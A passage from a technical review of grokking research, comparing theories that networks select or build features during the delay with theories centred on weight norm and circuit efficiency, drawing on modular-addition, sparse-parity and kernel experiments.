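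In the case above, ordinary weight decay favoured sparsity only because each coefficient was a difference of squares. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) instead trained the coefficients directly and added a penalty of strength β. In one experiment, they recovered a list of 100 coefficients, five nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and found the true coefficients much later.

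After the fit, the L1 penalty moves every nonzero coefficient towards zero by the same amount, ηβ, at each step, while the training loss counteracts any change that would worsen the fit. The experiments used η = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, so each move was one millionth. Without the counteracting effect of the training loss, removing an error of 0.5 would take 500,000 steps. The measured step at which the model generalised was roughly proportional to the largest coefficient error in the memorised solution, divided by ηβ.

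Notsawo and colleagues also prove that the delay scales as 1/(ηβ) for penalties in general, provided that training can fit the data without moving far from the initial weights and that the solution the penalty favours generalises. In the formula of Lyu and colleagues, the delay depends on the learning rate and the strength of the decay in the same way. In both results, training ends at a solution the penalty favours, and takes longer to reach it when the penalty is weaker.

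Ordinary weight decay could not recover the sparse coefficients, whatever the size of the initial weights. It shrinks large coefficients faster than small ones and does not favour setting any of them to zero. In the example with x = (1, 0.5), the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4), which lazy training also finds.

A late drop in test error doesn't show that a model has found the right features, because weight decay can produce one without them. If the coefficients in that example start at (0, 10), training first fits the label, moving them to (−3.2, 8.4), and the model predicts 8.4 for the input (0, 1). Weight decay then slowly pulls the coefficients to (0.8, 0.4), and the prediction falls to 0.4 but never reaches 0. Notsawo and colleagues saw the same pattern and call it "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work on linear classifiers.

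The new experiments led to a different conclusion from Lyu and colleagues' on whether large initial weights and weak weight decay generally lead to grokking. The results are compatible, because the earlier theorem requires the initial output to be zero, and in the new experiments it was not. More fundamentally, the derivatives of a plain linear model with respect to its coefficients are just the inputs, so the theorem's early and late solutions coincide, whereas squaring the coefficients makes them differ.

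L1 and ordinary weight decay also produced grokking in a ReLU network learning addition modulo 97, and a smaller ηβ lengthened the delay with either penalty.

### Waves inside a neuron

In the linear examples, the data determine which coefficients grow, because some inputs are useful and others are not. In modular addition with a prime p, however, every frequency works equally well in the trigonometric solution, and relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other. The data therefore don't favour any frequency, so the random initial weights must determine which ones the network learns.

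The analysis by He and colleagues describes how this happens inside each neuron. A neuron has one incoming weight for each number and one outgoing weight for each possible answer. For each frequency, the incoming weights contain a wave of size A with some horizontal shift φ (its phase), and the outgoing weights contain a wave of size B with phase ψ. A neuron that squares its input combines the waves in a and b into a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The outgoing wave helps most when its phase matches, so the relevant quantity is the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. While all the weights are small, the sizes follow

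dA/dt ≈ 2pAB cos D and dB/dt ≈ pA² cos D.

The waves grow fastest when D is zero and shrink when D is between 90 and 270 degrees. D moves towards zero, and faster as the waves get larger. If A and B start out equal, the sine of D has fallen to one fourteenth of its initial value by the time B has doubled.

In these equations, the growth rate rises with size, whereas in the linear model it depends only on g. If gradients in the linear model are equal and constant, a u that starts 10 per cent larger than another stays 10 per cent larger. For two perfectly aligned waves with A = √2 × B, the equations reduce to dB/dt = 2pB². If one wave starts 10 per cent larger than the other, it is ten times as large as the other by the time it has grown 90-fold. Small differences in starting size can therefore decide which wave dominates.

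He and colleagues describe this as a competition between frequencies, but in this early stage each wave grows as it would alone, and one becomes large first. They call it a lottery ticket mechanism, although it involves no pruning and the "tickets" are waves instead of subnetworks.

The proof covers only part of this account. It assumes that neurons square their input, that all the waves in a neuron start at the same size, and that training uses the complete addition table, very small initial weights and infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment dominates with high probability. The evidence on unequal initial sizes comes from simulations, in which waves that started larger and better aligned were also larger after 10,000 steps. ReLU neurons behaved similarly in experiments, although small waves appeared at multiples of the main frequency.

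The result also applies to each neuron separately. Neurons start with different random weights, which is why the network for p = 23 kept all 11 frequencies. To test whether fewer frequencies would be enough, He et al. built networks with 128 neurons of fixed strength. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11.

All of this concerns training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen sums to test generalisation. To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of the table with strong weight decay and measured three stages. In the first, which ended at about step 2,200, the network fitted the training set. Test accuracy had already reached about 70 per cent, but the correct answers were for training sums with their two numbers swapped, which this network cannot distinguish from the originals. By the end of this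 stage, each neuron had a leading frequency mixed with weaker ones.

In the second stage, up to about step 10,000, the leading waves kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. The weight norm was still rising in this stage and fell only in the third, when test accuracy slowly approached 100 per cent. These stages are observations, and the theorem does not cover the missing data or the weight decay. They are consistent with generalisation being delayed while weaker features are removed, but He and colleagues do not show that removal alone determines how long the delay lasts.

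*Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a preprint by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), addresses two gaps in this account. He and colleagues assume from the outset that waves are the right components to examine, and Wang and colleagues derive this from the training data. For each value of a, the table that matches b to the answer is a shift by a places, and waves are the only patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged apart from their phase. They also include weight decay. If the three waves belonging to one neuron and frequency (one for each input and one for the output) are aligned and have the same size m, their equations reduce to

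dm/dt = Cm² − λm,

where C is a constant. A wave that starts above λ/C grows and one that starts below it dies out, so weight decay turns the initial differences into a threshold for survival.

In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had one strongly dominant frequency. The selection was between neurons as well as within them, unlike in the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues studied. The equations again assume small initial weights, so they describe the start of training better than the period after memorisation.

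### Which frequencies survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the initial weights predict the outcome in a different kind of network. It represented each number modulo 59 with an embedding, a list of 128 trainable weights, and passed the embeddings of both inputs through two hidden layers. The random initial embeddings contained all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strengths. After training, usually three to five remained and the rest had faded almost to zero.

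Ding and colleagues trained networks from 10 random initial embeddings, 50 times each, with new random weights elsewhere and a new choice of training data every time. Frequencies that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. They also changed the strength of a single frequency by hand. It survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest and rarely when they made it much weaker, which supports a causal link.

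The initially strongest frequency did not always survive, however, and it can also lose on other group operations. Frequencies whose strength fell more slowly in the first few steps were more likely to survive, which fits the idea that alignment with the rest of the network matters as well as size. A classifier that used both the initial strength and this early change separated surviving from dead frequencies with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency dies is right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. Unless the comparison used equal numbers of surviving and dead frequencies, the classifier adds little to the evidence from the interventions.

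Ding and colleagues also removed frequencies from the embedding before training. When they kept only the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network learned the task well, and faster than before. Two frequencies chosen at random worked poorly. But choosing the strongest two required information from a finished run, as do masks from a trained network.

When they kept only the strongest frequency, the network ended up with four. Three of them had started at exactly zero in the embedding, so training must have created them there, presumably with help from the random weights in the hidden layers. Removed frequencies also came back when they kept only one or two random ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of selection, in which training can only strengthen what the embedding already contains. An initial advantage makes a frequency more likely to survive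 but isn't necessary.

The frequencies also seemed to affect one another. Ding and colleagues fitted equations to the first 1,000 steps, letting each frequency's growth depend on the strength of the others, and found that some pairs helped each other and others held each other back. The equations of He and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues have no such interactions, but they apply to small initial weights, and Ding and colleagues started with much larger ones. Because Ding and colleagues fitted their equations to data, the interactions they found need not be direct effects of one frequency on another.

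In these runs, the gradient on the embedding peaked at around step 100 and had almost vanished by step 1,000, after which weight decay caused most of the further change. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. Ding and colleagues used strong weight decay to make grokking happen quickly, so their experiments show which frequencies survive but not whether selecting them accounts for a long delay.

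## The view that features are built during the delay

When Ding and colleagues deleted frequencies from an embedding, training restored some of them, so gradient descent can supply features that part of a network lacks. A rival to the selection hypothesis holds that building features takes up most of the delay. On this view, the network first fits its training set with the features its random weights provide. These suit the task badly, so test accuracy stays low until training has changed them. Much of the evidence comes from comparing real networks with an idealised network whose features never change.

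### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network's output on training example x′ falls short of the label by e. With squared error, one step of gradient descent on that example changes the weights by ηe∇f(x′), where η is the learning rate and ∇f(x′) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The output on any other input x then changes by about

ηe × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

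K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much learning one example moves the output on another, so it works as a measure of similarity between inputs. In lazy training the derivatives barely change, and the initial weights therefore determine the kernel for the whole run. If the initial output is zero, the trained network computes

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

with one coefficient for each training example, set so that the function matches the labels. This is called kernel regression. For a plain linear model, K is the ordinary product x · x′. With the single example (1, 0.5) and label 1, the coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same wrong answer that lazy training gave in the previous section.

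A wide enough network can usually fit its training set this way. Whether it also generalises depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are output patterns ranked by eigenvalue. Lazy training learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and from few examples, but needs many more examples to learn the rest. When the true rule consists of patterns with small eigenvalues, the kernel is misaligned with the task, and the network fits the training set without learning the rule.

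### Poor initial features and a late start

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking arises when the initial kernel is misaligned with the task, training starts out lazy so that the network learns features late, and the training set is large enough for a feature-learning network to generalise but too small for training and test loss to fall together.

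They tested this on a regression problem in which the label is ½(β · x)² for a hidden direction β in a space of D dimensions. Their network computes

f(x) = (α/N) × Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

where the sum runs over N neurons. The output weights all stay at 1, so training can only change the neurons' incoming weights. For a wide network, the initial kernel is x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)². It gives linear functions the eigenvalue 1/D and most quadratic functions 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the linear eigenvalue is 200 times as large, although the labels contain no linear part at all. Kernel regression needs a number of examples of order D² to learn the rule, whereas a network that turns its neurons towards β needs only order D.

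With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, training loss fell early while test loss rose. Kumar and colleagues split the test loss into three parts, which came from the wrong overall scale, poor alignment with β and a spurious linear component. The linear component caused the early rise. The neurons began to align with β after 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the training set, and test loss then fell. A network trained on 50 examples never generalised, and one trained on 120 grokked. With 500 examples, training and test loss fell together.

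The scale α controls how far the features move. With α = 100, the weights have to move only about a hundredth as far as with α = 1 to change the output by the same amount. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² so that all the networks began fitting at a similar speed. Small values of α removed the delay, larger ones lengthened it, and very large ones led to a poor final test loss because the features hardly changed. In the two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had roughly the same effect as quadrupling α, which would explain why large initial weights often produce grokking. Earlier researchers had used large initial weights to induce grokking on handwritten digits, and a smaller α removed it without changing those weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, accordingly treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation.

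In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues held α fixed and varied the labels. When the labels were the top eigenfunction of the initial kernel, the network generalised at once. With the 70th eigenfunction it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from the data it had. They also mixed a small amount of the final solution into the initial weights, and the early rise in test loss disappeared. That result also fits the selection hypothesis, since even a small amount of the solution gave the network a useful start.

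The account does not require weight decay, but weight decay can end lazy training sooner by keeping the weights moving. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a preprint, analyses the same sequence as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by slow movement among solutions that all fit the training set.

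The transformer is also the weakest case for the account. Its loss diverged early from that of its linearised version, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a transition out of lazy training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

They did not calculate how much data the transition requires. The preprint *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates this for a related problem, in which the label again depends on a single hidden direction but not on its sign. For inputs with 5,000 dimensions, it predicts a threshold of about six examples per dimension. With five examples per dimension, the network learned nothing about the direction. Just above the threshold it grokked, and more data shortened the delay. With 50 examples per dimension, the gap between training and test loss was negligible. In this theory, the time needed to overfit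 does not depend on the dimension d, while the time needed to learn features is proportional to log d. Since log 5,000 is only about 8.5, the dimension alone would not produce a thousandfold delay like that in the 2022 division run.

### Why lazy training fails on modular addition

In a very wide network that receives the two numbers of a sum as separate symbols, the random initial weights treat all numbers alike. K therefore depends only on whether two sums share their first number, their second, both or neither. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the most similar training sums are the 12 others that start with 5 or end with 4. Changing only one number always changes the remainder, so none of these sums has the right answer, 2, and they all count against it.

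The effect can be calculated for squaring neurons with normally distributed weights when training adjusts only the output layer. After fitting all 48 other sums modulo 7, such a network gives the right answer to 5 + 4 a score of −0.09 and each of the six wrong answers a score of 0.18. More training data would not help, because 5 + 4 is the only sum the network was not trained on.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a more general result, also using symmetry. Relabelling the numbers arbitrarily would not change how gradient descent proceeds, so addition would be exactly as hard for a lazy network to learn as any scrambled version of the addition table. But the network's kernel is fixed before training, and one coefficient per training example is not enough to represent all those tables. For some constant C, any such method trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² sums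 has an expected squared error at least half that of always answering zero.

A network that has learned features needs less training data. Mohamadi and colleagues show that a two-layer network generalises from about p^(5/3) sums, up to constants and logarithms, if it fits them with a large enough margin and none of its weights is too large. Ignoring those factors, this is a p^(−1/3) share of the table, or 21 per cent for p = 113 and 12 per cent for p = 613. They constructed such a network by hand and found in experiments that gradient descent with a very weak penalty on the largest weight kept the weights small enough.

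A network can have a large squared error and still rank every right answer first, so the lower bound on error doesn't determine accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy. The squared error is also averaged over the whole table, including the training sums, so memorising a large share of the table lowers it without any generalisation. The constant C therefore doesn't mark where lazy training begins to generalise.

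They also measured the kernel during training. In the two-layer network it changed very little until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. A one-layer transformer behaved the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the early departure from linear behaviour that Kumar and colleagues saw. The two groups used different measures, and the later change in the kernel was so large that a moderate early change might look negligible by comparison.

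Smaller initial weights removed the delay here as well, but they did so by slowing memorisation. The network took longer to generalise than it did with larger initial weights.

### The kernel on sparse parity

An untrained wide network treats all input positions alike. With 40 positions and three hidden entries, its kernel gives equal weight to all 9,880 possible products, so lazy training needs a comparable number of examples. Merrill and colleagues used only 1,000, and their network eventually generalised, so something other than lazy training must have found the right product.

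In a workshop paper, *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024) followed the kernel's leading eigenfunctions through grokking. While the network was overfitting, these functions were not aligned with the inputs that determine the label, but they came to focus on those inputs as generalisation began. The preprint *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) found related evidence in modular addition, where the leading eigenfunctions of a trained network's kernel matched the network's waves, and changes in the eigenvalues marked the grokking transition. Both results concern timing, and neither shows that the change in the kernel caused test accuracy to rise, although the experiments with α make that more plausible.

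### Tian's three stages

The studies above treat the kernel as a whole and reveal little about what each neuron learns. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), later published as *Li2*, divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages and describes individual neurons.

In the first, the output layer fits the labels using the hidden layer's random features. The hidden neurons barely change, because the gradient that reaches them is mostly noise. But weight decay keeps pulling the output weights towards zero, which leaves a small error on the training examples, roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. This error carries information about the labels back to the hidden layer.

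In the second stage, each neuron uses that signal to learn a feature independently of the others. Tian proves that its incoming weights w then climb an energy function,

E(w) = ½ × Σ S_c²,

where the sum runs over the possible answers c. To obtain S_c, subtract the neuron's average output from its output on every training example, and add up the results for the examples with answer c. The energy is high when the neuron responds differently to examples with different answers. A neuron that responds only to a has zero energy on the complete addition table, because every answer occurs exactly once with each value of a.

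For neurons that square their input, Tian describes all the local maxima of this function. If the total size of the weights is held constant, the table is complete and the modulus is odd, every maximum is a wave of a single frequency. This is because the energy is a sum over all frequencies of the wave's power in the weights for a times its power in the weights for b, so splitting the power equally between two frequencies halves the energy. Addition modulo 71 has 35 frequencies, and a neuron climbs towards one of them from its random starting point.

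Leaving out training data can change the energy's maxima. Tian shows that a random sample of about M log M sums is enough to preserve the maxima for addition modulo M. With very uneven data, the only maxima may be features that memorise particular examples. In between, both kinds can exist. When Tian trained on 20 per cent of the sums modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to waves, while 0.005 led to memorising features with higher energy. A network can therefore leave lazy training, build new features and still fail to generalise.

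The third stage begins when the neurons have changed enough to affect one another's gradients. Neurons with similar outputs then push each other apart. Once some frequencies have been learned, the gradient changes so that only the missing frequencies remain as maxima. This differs from the simple account of selection, in which whatever is already strong gets stronger.

Tian does not calculate how long the transitions between stages take. The analysis predicts that when weight decay is weak, the network learns features at a rate proportional to the decay. Weight decay is not essential in this analysis, because a high learning rate or small initial output weights can also send a useful signal to the hidden layer before the output layer has fitted the labels.

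### Disputes and refinements

Tian writes that multiplying the output by a factor above 1 speeds up grokking and cites Kumar and colleagues for this, but they reported the opposite. Tian's derivation applies when the initial output weights are small, and under it, too large a factor can hinder feature learning. The adjusted learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since without the adjustment a larger output scale speeds up the early steps.

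In the preprint *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) repeated Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71, training a network of 2,048 squaring neurons on 40 per cent of the sums. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within 25 passes through the training data, and test accuracy passed 50 per cent at a median of 102 passes over 15 runs. Without weight decay, test accuracy never passed 50 per cent in 400 passes.

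Xu then examined the 200 most similar pairs of neurons. The sign of their interaction agreed with Tian's repulsion rule in 86.5 per cent of cases after 50 passes and 98.5 per cent after 300. A run with ReLU neurons reached 100 per cent. But the rule follows algebraically from the definition of the interaction, whatever features the network has learned, so this agreement is not evidence that repulsion shapes training. The median similarity of these pairs rose from 0.20 to 0.64 over the same period. Any repulsion was too weak to keep them apart, which is unsurprising when 2,048 neurons share 35 frequencies. Xu also used the weight updates to measure a separate sign of neurons settling into shared directions. It appeared in all 15 runs with squaring neurons, but only about 35 passes after test accuracy reached 99 per cent. It appeared in none of the 15 ReLU runs, although they also grokked.

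Xu's runs with different amounts of weight decay broadly support Tian's prediction about speed. Halving the decay from 0.0001 to 0.00005 raised the median number of passes before generalisation from 174 to 312, and one run at 0.00001 generalised after 1,527 passes. Above 0.0002, more decay made no difference. In the formulas of Lyu and colleagues and of Notsawo and colleagues, the delay is also inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, so this relationship doesn't show whether features are built or selected.

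*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), another preprint, keeps Tian's stages but focuses on which kind of solution the network ends up with rather than how a neuron acquires a feature. It treats the stages' end points, the lazy solution and the one with learned features, as two places where training can settle, and compares them by calculating a measure of complexity for each.

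### Where the two views conflict

The view that features are built during the delay conflicts most clearly with Wentworth's version of selection, which amounts to lazy training and so fails on modular addition unless the network sees a large share of the addition table. A sufficiently wide random layer of squaring neurons has enough features at the start to express the whole table. Selection fails because gradient descent on the output weights does not favour the combination of features that does this over others that fit the training set.

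A changing kernel, on the other hand, is compatible with selection. The model with cᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² can only select among fixed inputs. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σ 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)xᵢxᵢ′,

so when training strengthens a few useful inputs, the kernel's leading functions come to focus on them. This is also what Bautiste and colleagues observed on sparse parity. To tell the two processes apart, researchers have to look at what the individual neurons compute before and after generalisation.

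Tian's second stage is nearly the same process as the competition between frequencies that He and colleagues describe, so it too is building when described in terms of neurons and selection when described in terms of frequencies. The two accounts agree on the final features and on the importance of the starting weights. They differ mainly on whether a frequency already present in a neuron with random weights counts as a feature.

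The two accounts disagree about what the network looks like when it has just memorised its training set. In Tian's first stage, the hidden neurons are still nearly random at that point. In the grokking run of He and colleagues, each neuron already had a leading frequency. The two runs used different shares of the table for training and different strengths of weight decay, so each description may be right for its own setting. Other experiments look directly for this kind of structure in memorising networks.

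## The view that weight norm and efficiency drive the change

Selecting and building both explain where useful features come from, whereas a third view holds that a solution's weight norm matters more than its origin. Once a network has memorised its training set, the training loss is close to zero and has little effect on the weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. This favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights, whatever features they use. If the general solution has the smaller norm, training should drift towards it, and more slowly when weight decay is weaker. Lyu and colleagues, Notsawo and colleagues, and Xu all reported an inverse relationship between delay and penalty strength, as this view would predict.

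### Weights that are too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured how loss depends on the weight norm alone. They trained networks at many different norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep each norm fixed. Plotted against the norm, training loss formed an L, high at small norms and near zero above a certain norm. Test loss formed a U, lowest in a middle range that they call the "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts above this range can fit its training set without entering the zone.

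If weight decay is the only force on the weights after that, the norm falls exponentially from its initial value w₀ and reaches the zone, at norm w_c, after

ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ)

training steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a network whose weights are twice too large needs about 700 steps. With λ = 0.01 it needs about 70,000. The formula is nearly the same as that of Lyu and colleagues, with w₀/w_c in place of α.

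Liu and colleagues tested this view on a small network that learned to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. With initial weights at half the standard size, the network generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. At twice the standard size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay, and generalised sooner with strong decay. The time to fit the training set did not depend on the strength of the decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. The inverse relationship also held for a transformer learning addition modulo 113, over a roughly hundredfold range of decay strengths.

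Large initial weights also produced grokking outside arithmetic. On handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights, and test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. On film reviews, a network with initial weights six times the standard size fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. On a task about molecules, tripling the initial weights delayed the drop in test loss to about step 10,000. That run used no weight decay, so something other than weight decay, perhaps a bias in gradient descent, must have moved the network towards a general solution.

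Grokking on modular addition needs a further explanation because it occurs with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues found that the transformer's norm rose during memorisation, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its initial value as the network generalised. They attribute this to the way the network represents the numbers. The later layers have to store about p² separate sums if the representation is random, but only have to distinguish about p cases if it is well ordered, which takes smaller weights. A norm that suits a random representation is therefore too large for a well-ordered one.

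In their simplified model of this process, the norm first shrinks freely until the training loss begins to rise. The network then moves along the edge of the low-loss region, where its weights can shrink further only if its representation improves. The total time is

(L + h tan θ)/(ηλ),

where L is the fall in the logarithm of the norm, h is the improvement in the representation, and θ is an angle that describes the edge and gets smaller with more data. The formula correctly implies that more data shortens the delay. But h measures a change in features, so on the task where grokking is most dramatic, the norm account includes feature learning as one of its parts.

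Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated the delay on modular addition by starting from smaller weights and holding the norm constant. This shows that the norm doesn't have to fall for the network to generalise, as long as it is small enough throughout. However, smaller initial weights also make training less lazy, which could also explain the result, and Kumar and colleagues removed grokking on handwritten digits without shrinking the weights. In He and colleagues' grokking run, test loss fell while the norm was still rising. The norm of the whole network is therefore an unreliable guide to when it generalises. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* tests this more directly by comparing networks with equal norms.

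### The efficiency of a circuit

A stronger version of the view considers how much weight norm each solution inside the network needs. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use "circuit" to mean any internal mechanism that turns an input into scores for the possible answers. A circuit's efficiency is the score it gives the correct answer per unit of weight norm. This ratio can change when the circuit is scaled up, so in their mathematical model they compare P, the norm each circuit needs to produce the same average score. A lower P means a more efficient circuit.

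The usual classification loss and weight decay together determine how strong a circuit becomes. Once every training answer is right, larger scores still lower the loss by making the network more confident, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A more efficient circuit produces more confidence for the same penalty, so it ends up stronger when the two pressures balance. Grokking follows if a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the training set, and the general one is more efficient but slower to learn.

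To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed tables of answers with adjustable strengths. The memorising table needed twice the norm of the general one for the same score. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so its speed of growth depended on its starting values, as in the linear model with squared coefficients. They slowed the general table's growth by starting one of its two numbers at 0.005 instead of 1. The memorising table took over first, and the general one replaced it after starting to grow noticeably at about step 2,500. Test loss never fell when the general table was the one that needed more norm, and there was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed. The simulation doesn't explain why the general table would learn slowly, because that was set by hand.

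The model also predicts whether the weaker circuit disappears. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. The weight penalty for running the circuit at strength s is then proportional to P² × s^(2/κ). If κ is 2 or more, each extra unit of strength costs no more than the last, so the cheapest choice is to put everything into the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, extra strength gets steadily more expensive, and both circuits survive, with strengths proportional to

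P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. Halving a circuit's cost therefore makes it eight times as strong.

### Why more data favours the general solution

The theory still has to explain why the general circuit should be more efficient. Varma and colleagues derive this from the size of the training set. Compare a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. The second can't be more efficient on average, because it would then also have been the better solution for the first D examples. If the first network already answers the new example correctly, its weights don't need to change. If it doesn't, the network needs extra weight norm to fit that example.

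A general circuit answers every new example correctly, so its cost P_G stays the same as the data grow. A memorising circuit fails on almost every new example, so its cost P_M(D) keeps rising. For very few examples memorising should be cheaper, which implies a crossover at the critical dataset size D_crit, where

P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

Suppose that each memorised example needs its own weights, with a norm of 1, and that the general circuit needs a norm of 30. The squares of the norms add up, so memorising D examples needs a norm of √D, which reaches 30 at D = 900. Training should favour the memorising circuit below 900 examples and the general circuit above 900. The strength of weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally, so the theory predicts that weaker decay will slow the transition but leave the critical size unchanged.

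Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 to measure the weight norm that memorising and generalising networks each need for a given correct score. To obtain networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels. To obtain networks that only generalise, they trained on large parts of the table and checked that over 95 per cent of the size of the scores came from the wave method. They then varied the weight decay, the random start and the number of examples. Memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while generalising networks needed the same norm regardless of the number of examples. The norm needed also varied considerably between random starts, perhaps because networks that use different frequencies differ in efficiency.

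### Ungrokking

If efficiency determines which solution a network learns, a network that has learned the general solution should return to memorising when it continues training on fewer than D_crit examples. Varma and colleagues named this "ungrokking" and tested it by training transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continuing on a small subset of them. They varied the size of the subset and the strength of the weight decay, and measured test accuracy once training had settled.

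Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell to nearly zero when the subset was small enough. The drop was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. Nine other tasks, including modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, gave similar results, although the transition point depended on weight decay in a few of them.

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is an unusual case because the network sees no new examples and already answers all the remaining ones correctly, so the training error does little to change it. Ungrokking is the best evidence that efficiency matters independently of whether the network has found the right features.

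### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, D_crit, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory allows either one circuit to take over completely or the network to settle on a mixture and generalise late but only partly, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking". They trained 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of D_crit. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, and one of them settled at 83 per cent test accuracy.

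Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55 per cent accuracy after 8 million passes through the training set and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a second, more efficient general circuit.

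These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory is compatible with either outcome. They also fit the formula for κ poorly. In a plain ReLU network without bias terms, κ equals the number of layers, so any network with two or more layers should end with a single winner. Shah has since said that the measurements seemed to contradict the assumed power law, though they may not have captured exactly the right quantities.

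The critical dataset size, D_crit, also depends on the network's starting weights. A network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits gradient descent finds. Solutions that a network has found can be ranked by efficiency, but efficiency doesn't determine which ones it will find.

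### Which theories predicted these results

In an interview with Filan, Varma argued that ungrokking rules out some rival explanations. If the delay were only the time needed to find a good representation, nothing would cause a network that had already found one to lose it when the training set shrank. The idea that the network moves at random until it reaches the general solution, as in Shah's original account, either makes no prediction about ungrokking or predicts that it won't happen.

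Shah gave a similar answer when a reader asked which other theories had made the same predictions. Shah thought most of them made no prediction either way. For example, semi-grokking conflicted with the theory of large initial weights only if that theory meant that little besides initial size mattered. Shah added that if the wandering continued after generalisation, some networks should have ungrokked without any change in the data, which did not happen even in very long runs. The reader objected that a theory of grokking should lose credit if it makes no prediction about a grokking experiment. Shah replied that partial theories are normal in science, but agreed that it is useful to know where each one makes no prediction.

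Shah also now accepts that the general solution develops smoothly, as Pope had argued in their earlier dispute, and that the network does not find it by chance. But Shah thinks the efficiency results support another part of the original explanation, that memorising produces less confident answers than generalising.

Some theories outside this exchange seem to predict ungrokking. According to Lyu and colleagues, the late phase of training favours the largest margin for a given weight norm, which is close to Varma and colleagues' idea of efficiency. On a small enough training set, the memorising solution could have the larger margin. The selection hypothesis is also compatible with ungrokking if efficiency helps determine which features grow stronger. But ungrokking counts against a version of the hypothesis in which useful features stay dominant simply because they are already strong.

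### A race between memorising and generalising

The efficiency account assumes that networks memorise faster than they generalise, but Song and Ye found this only in larger networks. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo each of ten primes between 97 and 139, using half of each table. They measured memorisation time as the number of passes a network needed to reach 99 per cent training accuracy on random labels that carried as much information as the training set. Generalisation time was the number of passes needed to reach 99 per cent test accuracy on division.

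They estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, treating the answers as random would take about 43,000 bits, so about 55,000 weights should be enough to memorise them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, had earlier found that larger networks can memorise more random labels on a table of the same size. Song and Ye found that larger networks also memorise faster. If f is the share of the network's storage that the training set would fill, then

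memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) passes.

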